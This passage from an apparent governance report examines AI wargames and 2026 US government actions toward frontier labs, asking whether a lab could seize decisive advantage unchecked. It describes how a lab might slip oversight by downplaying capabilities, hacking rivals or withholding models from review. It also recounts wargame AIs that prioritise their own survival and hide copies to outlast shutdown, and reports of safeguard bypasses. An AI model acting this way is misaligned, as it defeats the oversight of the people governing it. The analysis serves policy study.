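Many of the players' recommendations would have helped American labs. They debated what was holding the companies back and often favored investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw ways to give the labs proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The main disagreement was about China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

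Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. A review by several departments does little harm if the technology will spread gradually, but if the first country to reach AGI keeps its advantage and China might get there within a year, the review could take up most of the available time. These players also gave more weight to measures that would help the United States win but could destabilize its relations with China.

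This suggests that officials might act much faster than usual if they believed a company was close to decisive advantage, but would probably keep to their normal pace if they doubted it. A company that wanted chips or classified data would therefore have to convince them that it was close, while one that planned a lab-led exit would benefit from their doubts and have a reason to play down what its model could do.

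In the scenario, the company comes forward voluntarily, so the government doesn't face the hardest part of its task. The company also wants something that many officials are happy to give. Predd and colleagues' results fit Cheng and Katzke's expectation that the United States would avoid slowing its own AI research, but don't show how the same players would have treated a company that asked to be left alone.

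### Officials without information or a plan

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The government first faces a cyberattack that nobody can trace. It hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take control of factories.

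In every run, the players argued about who had launched the attack, because their response depended on the answer. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. Preparing for war with China while asking for its help would be very hard. Uncertainty about further attacks made players more willing to take aggressive, even disruptive, measures.

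The same problem would arise if a company tried the most forceful kind of lab-led exit and secretly hacked its competitors. Officials in Washington and Beijing would see the damage before they knew who had caused it, and each government might suspect the other. This could start an international crisis before either government identified the company. The players mainly suspected China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so an American company might escape suspicion for a while.

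The players doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or how officials would get the companies that build and operate them to cooperate. In the second turn they discussed ways to attack the AI, from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The government would need information from the owners of the affected networks to follow what the AI was doing, and might need help from AI labs to analyze it, because most of the experts work there. If the crisis had started in a leading lab, the officials trying to restrain that lab might also depend on its staff to explain what was happening.

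Even a catastrophe caused by AI would not necessarily lead officials to take control of the labs, and the AI company may not be their first concern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the states and groups that might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning, which makes sense when a virus is already spreading.

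*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran in Washington in April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign states and received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier lab might have lost control of its AI. They later learned of possible foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation, and doubted that anybody could write one that covered every contingency. By June 2026, the actual US government had found a way to take two released models offline within a day, but it improvised the response.

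Governments have also helped to organize exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in 2025 that led to *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI. The UK AI Security Institute helped develop three more exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

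In these European exercises, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. The players could not check the model's risks independently, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses its leverage over the first developer.

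The players thought public funding and government purchases could give officials leverage to demand more information from the company. But acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and harming a strategic asset the government had paid for. Closer ties to a lab may therefore not always give a government more control, because officials with a stake in the lab might learn of its plans sooner but be slower to interfere. They might lose that reluctance if the lab threatened the state itself, which FlowGPT's developer never does.

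### Games in which companies have players

In RAND's exercises, AI companies appear only in the briefings and cannot respond to the officials' decisions. Intelligence Rising, a board game about a race to advanced AI, gives companies their own teams. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play, some as governments such as China and the United States and others as companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed.

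By 2024, its facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years. They found that state policy was usually reactive and slow, and that governments often tried to nationalize companies or form partnerships with them near the end of the game. This is the most direct evidence from any of these exercises that governments leave the labs alone for a long time and then try to take control.

Government teams may try to nationalize late because AI is most powerful near the end of the game, which gives them more reason to act. They may also be more willing because they know the game is nearly over and they won't have to run a nationalized company or face its shareholders in court. The finding comes from the facilitators' experience, so "often" is not a measured frequency. It also covers only what governments tried to do, and a company that had already completed its plan might not care about an attempt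 in the last round.

The AI Futures Project runs a longer and more elaborate game based on *AI 2027*, in which one player acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. Adler rolled dice for the AI's values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Its abilities then grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the other players did to prepare.

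*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, whose players included former senior officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players responded about as forcefully as governments could, by shutting down AI servers around the world. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI had hidden copies of itself on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed afterward that it would probably find a way to regain power.

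A private company would find it harder to survive such a shutdown than this AI did, because its staff could be arrested and it needs large data centers. But the example shows that even if a government decided to act immediately after a warning, its action could take effect months too late, especially if it needed other countries to cooperate.

The AI Futures Project has also run variants in which one government is unusually competent and takes AI risk very seriously. In one, the US president led an international pause, much as in *AI 2040*, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In another variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it also found American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected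 real people would, and the AIs won easily.

China's position in "Optimal China" was weak because it had little to offer a US government and a leading lab that did not fear losing control of AI. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers during the game, which made Taiwan's chip production more important because new chips then made up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. In a power struggle inside a US lab, it mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions.

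Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so one session is weak evidence that a rival state would be helpless. The game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate or build up its own computing power. Still, the two variants together suggest that it matters which government is alarmed, because the host government can order a lab to stop, while a rival state has to persuade the host government or use force.

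### How much the organizers decide in advance

The organizers of each exercise settle some of the questions that matter most for a lab-led exit before anyone starts to play.

| Exercise | What the organizers decide | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | The company reveals its breakthrough and wants help | Whether to believe the company, and what to offer it |
| Robot Insurgency | Officials learn the attacker's identity after a week | What to do before and after they know |
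| European exercises | The government has funded the developer and cannot test its model | Whether and how to act against the developer |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and companies are in a race | Which policies to adopt, and whether to partner or nationalize |
| AI Futures Project | AI improves as fast as in *AI 2027* | Whether to cooperate, shut AI down or attack |

RAND's scenarios reveal little about how quickly a government would respond, because the story jumps to the second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first. The players advise a president who never answers, and they do not have to carry out their advice. The AI Futures Project's game does track time, but the organizers set how fast AI improves. If it improved at half that pace, the same decisions might come in time. The game's results are also not independent of the written scenario *AI 2027*, so agreement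 between the two adds little support to either. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on wargames when they wrote the scenario, and the game now takes its timeline from it.

Some conclusions follow almost directly from the games' aims. RAND's analysts set out to record which capabilities and plans the players felt they lacked, so a long list was to be expected. The list may well be accurate, but a well-prepared government would also have produced one. Intelligence Rising's stated purpose is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI as well as to explore possible futures, so its designers have a reason to make dangerous races prominent.

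The players are not typical officials either. For Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI, then for people from agencies that AI might affect and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's own experts. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single run. In another run, one official played with 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Four sessions with such different groups cannot establish what a typical National Security Council would do.

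This selection probably makes governments look quicker than they are. Players in an exercise called "Day After AGI" already know that the crisis will involve AI, and an expert is there to explain it. Real officials might first get a confusing report from a company or a rumor from an employee while they were busy with something else. But a real cabinet would also have intelligence agencies and weeks of staff work behind it, while players have two hours. A small group playing a government can also agree on a takeover without winning over Congress or defending it in court. This may partly explain why nationalization comes up so often in Intelligence Rising, while the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave any kind of government-led project only a 34% chance.

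The facilitator of an open-ended game has a great deal of influence, because they have to decide whether surprising moves work, often within minutes. One player in the AI Futures Project's game was frustrated that the game's response to creative strategies depended on how much time the game master had. That would be a serious problem for testing a lab-led exit, in which the company would try something unprecedented. If the company announced that its AI had disabled every competitor, the outcome would depend on whether the facilitator found the claim plausible.

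The clearest shared finding of the exercises is that officials would depend on AI companies for information. The players in Two Moonshots could not verify the company's claim, those in Robot Insurgency expected to need the labs' expertise, and the European officials relied on the developer's account of its risks. The European organizers built that dependence into the scenario. But in RAND's US exercises, even players who knew an unusual amount about AI and had an expert in the room thought the government needed outside help, so a less prepared cabinet would probably need it more.

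There is also fairly broad agreement that governments would look for ways to work with companies. Players in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for cooperation, those in Robot Insurgency suggested partnerships with labs, and governments in Intelligence Rising sought partnerships as well as nationalization. An offer of partnership would suit a lab that wanted official support, but if a lab wanted to act alone, refusing the offer could give officials their first reason to suspect that something was wrong.

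## US orders and threats against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to change the terms on which the US military used its AI, and the government punished the company for it. In June, a government order on a separate matter led Anthropic to take two models off the market. Unlike wargame players, who can stop once they have given their advice, the officials in these disputes also had to deal with what courts, customers and other agencies did next.

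### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the policy. At first the limits did not trouble the Defense Department, which gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

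In fall 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. While they were negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

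At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) made both threats public on the day of the meeting.

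Amodei refused on 26 February and gave a separate reason for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, which existing law does not anticipate. He thought weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement might prove necessary one day, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

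The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Michael also accused the company of wanting a role in approving military operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the department before the deadline that the company did not object to that operation.

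At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and similar users to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither post cited any legal authority. Agencies obeyed anyway, with the government's personnel office blocking Claude the same day and the Treasury announcing the following Monday that it was dropping all Anthropic products.

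The formal measures were narrower than the posts. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March excluded it from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or through a contractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei told customers they could keep using Claude for anything outside their Pentagon contracts. The department did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it kept negotiating. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael replied to Amodei's latest draft by email and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

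The Pentagon found other suppliers within hours. OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms, and OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the two posts. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", and he later apologized for the tone. Many people at the rival companies sided with Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. Several technology trade associations also filed in its support. This support may have helped Anthropic in court.

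### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two different procurement laws. One determination dated 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March, after it had sued, according to its brief in the Washington case (Anthropic, 2026).

On 26 March, the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one of the designations. Michael called her decision "a disgrace", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. This was largely true for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the second designation was still in force.

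On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend that designation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were unwilling to manage how the military got its AI during an active conflict. In early June the department reviewed the designation and upheld it, Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

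Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic in her final decision on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the means to access, change or shut down a copy that the military was running. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, and Lin attributed that distrust mainly to Amodei's public criticism. She also noted that officials had accused Anthropic of being a potential saboteur while still trying to sign a contract with it, and that from April several agencies had worked with it on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills. MeriTalk notes that the ruling left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

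Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority thought the Pentagon's decision was reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim.

The rulings concern different laws and rest on different ideas of what a lab could do to its customer. Lin stressed that Anthropic has no remote switch. A model could still refuse an order because of its training, and the government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behavior before delivery. Such a change would be close to the hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. This is a sensible worry for an army, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic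 had done it or planned to, and the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and the boycott.

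### The June export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous, particularly those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program that uses Anthropic's models to defend software against attack.

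Within days, people reported ways around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), a well-known figure on X claimed on 10 June to have defeated them. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

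On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards.

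CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic complied while arguing that the order was a mistake. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It had an interest in making the flaw look minor, but it named the models it had used, so others could check the claim.

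Outside observers disagreed about the government's motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes both. Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so it objected to the lack of a clear legal process rather than to the power itself.

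No customer or partner kept access to either model through the first two weeks. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which Anthropic has not named. The remaining Glasswing partners, including those in other countries, waited longer. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The executive order of 2 June had rejected licensing for new models, but Anthropic needed something much like a license for these 18 days.

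Anthropic made some concessions to get the models back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. It also promised to

- give government testers expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and about patterns of misuse;
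- set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it;
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick described similar terms, under which Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of these terms extended what the company was already doing, since for nearly two years it had let the government test its models before release.

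### How fast the government moved

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From ultimatum to government-wide ban | 24 to 27 February | 3 days |
| From Trump's post to the first agencies cutting off Claude | 27 February | Same day |
| From lawsuit to Lin's temporary order | 9 to 26 March | 17 days |
| From lawsuit to Lin's final ruling | 9 March to 27 August | 171 days |
| From lawsuit to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 9 March to 25 September | 200 days |
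| From release of Fable 5 to the export order | 9 to 12 June | 3 days |
| From the order's arrival to shutdown | 12 June | Same night |
| From the order to its withdrawal | 12 to 30 June | 18 days |

The executive branch can evidently act within days, which counts against the view that governments are always too slow to matter. It acted quickly in June partly because officials restricted the models before checking what they could do, a step that normally comes first. They then spent two and a half weeks examining the models with Anthropic's help. Officials who suspected that a lab was close to a decisive advantage could do the same, so a lab could not safely rely on having extra time while they verified its abilities.

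The government moved more slowly than the February dates suggest. The department had been asking for new terms since the fall, several months before the first penalty. Nobody in the Pentagon seems to have treated the matter as urgent until the dispute became public. A lab that kept its negotiations quiet and polite might have gained a few months.

Courts quickly granted temporary relief in one case and refused it in the other. Both cases took about six months to reach a final decision, so only an early injunction like Lin's would preserve much of a lab's short lead.

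### Why Anthropic could refuse in February but not in June

In February the main penalty was the loss of customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers asked what the dispute meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But most of Anthropic's business came from other customers, and it was growing fast enough to afford losing the military's business. Grogan put the company's value at $380 billion in February. By June, with the Pentagon's designation still in force, a funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn.

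The export order was a legal command, and ignoring it would have exposed Anthropic and its staff to penalties. It also disrupted the company's newest product worldwide, in the same month the company had confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic obeyed within hours and then negotiated. Its refusal in February is therefore little evidence that a lab would defy a direct order, and its behavior in June suggests that a lab would obey one, at least when it loses only weeks of sales and expects to get the model back.

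Anthropic also had some leverage, because parts of the government wanted its models. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, only weeks after Trump had told every agency to drop the company. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. Agencies would presumably find a more capable model even harder to give up. That would protect a lab against being shut out, but also give officials a stronger motive to take control of the model.

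The June order would have done little to stop a lab-led exit, because inside the company it restricted only foreign staff. The concessions have a similar gap. They provide for tests before a "broad release", so a company that never intended to release a model could argue that testing was not yet due.

### How far the two cases carry over

Neither dispute involved a lab near decisive strategic advantage. The Pentagon wanted better terms for a product it already used, and the Commerce Department was worried about a flaw in a product that had been on sale for three days. The stakes were low enough that officials could compromise. They would be less willing to compromise if a company might soon be able to overpower the state. Judges would also have more reason to defer to the government than the D.C. Circuit had in a contract dispute, where it still deferred heavily.

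Both cases also involve a single company that the administration disliked. Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of it. A lab on friendly terms with the president might get a phone call instead of an order, or no attention at all. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it is unknown how the government would have treated them if they had refused. The hostility could also have made the government respond faster, because officials who already distrust a company need less persuading.

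The government found it much easier to stop Anthropic than to make it do something. With one letter, it took two models away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. Months of negotiation, an ultimatum and a designation did not get the Pentagon permission to use Claude for the two purposes that Anthropic had ruled out. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, whose models were good enough for its needs. If one lab had a decisive lead, the government would have no such substitutes. Neither the designation nor the export order put an official in charge of a training run, so they are poor evidence of how well the government could run one.

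## What the US government sees of unreleased models

Officials cannot stop or take charge of a training run unless they know it matters, so a lab's chance of acting alone depends partly on what the government knows about its unreleased models. In 2026 the US government learned a good deal about such models, mostly because the companies told it.

### The June order and the August framework

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and the administration began looking for a way to examine such models early. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses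 the tests to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would count, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so officials might see a model well before the public does. But the period depends on a planned release, so it never starts if a company doesn't intend to share the model with anyone.

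The order's threshold also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was extraordinary at AI research but unremarkable at hacking. Both skills draw heavily on programming, though, so a lab near decisive strategic advantage would probably have a model that met the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government's standards institute access to major new models before and after release, but not every frontier company had such an agreement. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Those staff may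 learn more about a model from daily use than testers do in a month, but they can use only what the company supplies.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies in the room learned the details. No single department or official was in charge of AI oversight, and the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work together.

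The framework exempts open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This hardly affects the question of a lab-led exit, because a company that wanted sole use of a powerful model would not publish its weights.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not released the framework's text in September. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked it to do so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise: keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers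 know whether they are under review.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how good the reviews are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake, because the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could fall below it without anyone noticing. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models.

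### Adam Conner's case that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a license, but that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. His Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), lists what the public still could not find out in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

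Conner's best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release after seeing its plans and the model's capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

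Conner is a critic of the administration, but people with different politics read the events the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes an involuntary licensing regime. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

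According to an analysis in Just Security, the order cites no law that would allow mandatory permits, and courts would quickly block any attempt to require them. That is probably right about a formal requirement. But a company that fears an export-control letter may wait for approval anyway, and it would then have no refusal to challenge in court.

Under an informal license of this kind, the government learns a lot about models that companies want to sell. Frontier AI is expensive to develop and sales help pay for it, so most labs can't avoid the review for long. But a lab that kept its best model for itself would not need approval for that model. Officials could still punish the lab by delaying its other products, but only if they suspected it was hiding something.

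### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

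The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". A company hiding a breakthrough would fall under the last, if any. By February, however, such a company might already have used up a lead of a few months.

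The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Michael will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so for now compliance depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

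Such a system would be useful when something goes wrong. Shortly before the August meeting at the White House, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed clear incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests. But a model that triples the speed of AI research and does exactly what its makers ask would not count as an incident, so they could comply fully with the task force's demand without ever mentioning it.

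### The cryptography secret

The government knew most about unreleased models in cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reports private conversations that began in the summer between AI labs, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

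The companies and the agencies kept this from the public for months. At some point the administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs paused. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, sooner than even the companies had expected.

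On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause in the research. The White House shared the statement, and Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" in a separate statement.

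In his account, published the next day, VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. He doesn't name the models, so some may be the ones the public already knew about (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6). If there were others, the government has exercised more control over unreleased models than any of its published documents describe.

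The NSA responded on 8 December, telling Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign intelligence services while advancing research that improves national security. The denial is general, and the part Lotz quotes does not address whether the government asked for a pause in cryptography or turned down particular models. An official could believe that pausing one dangerous line of work does not slow the technology as a whole.

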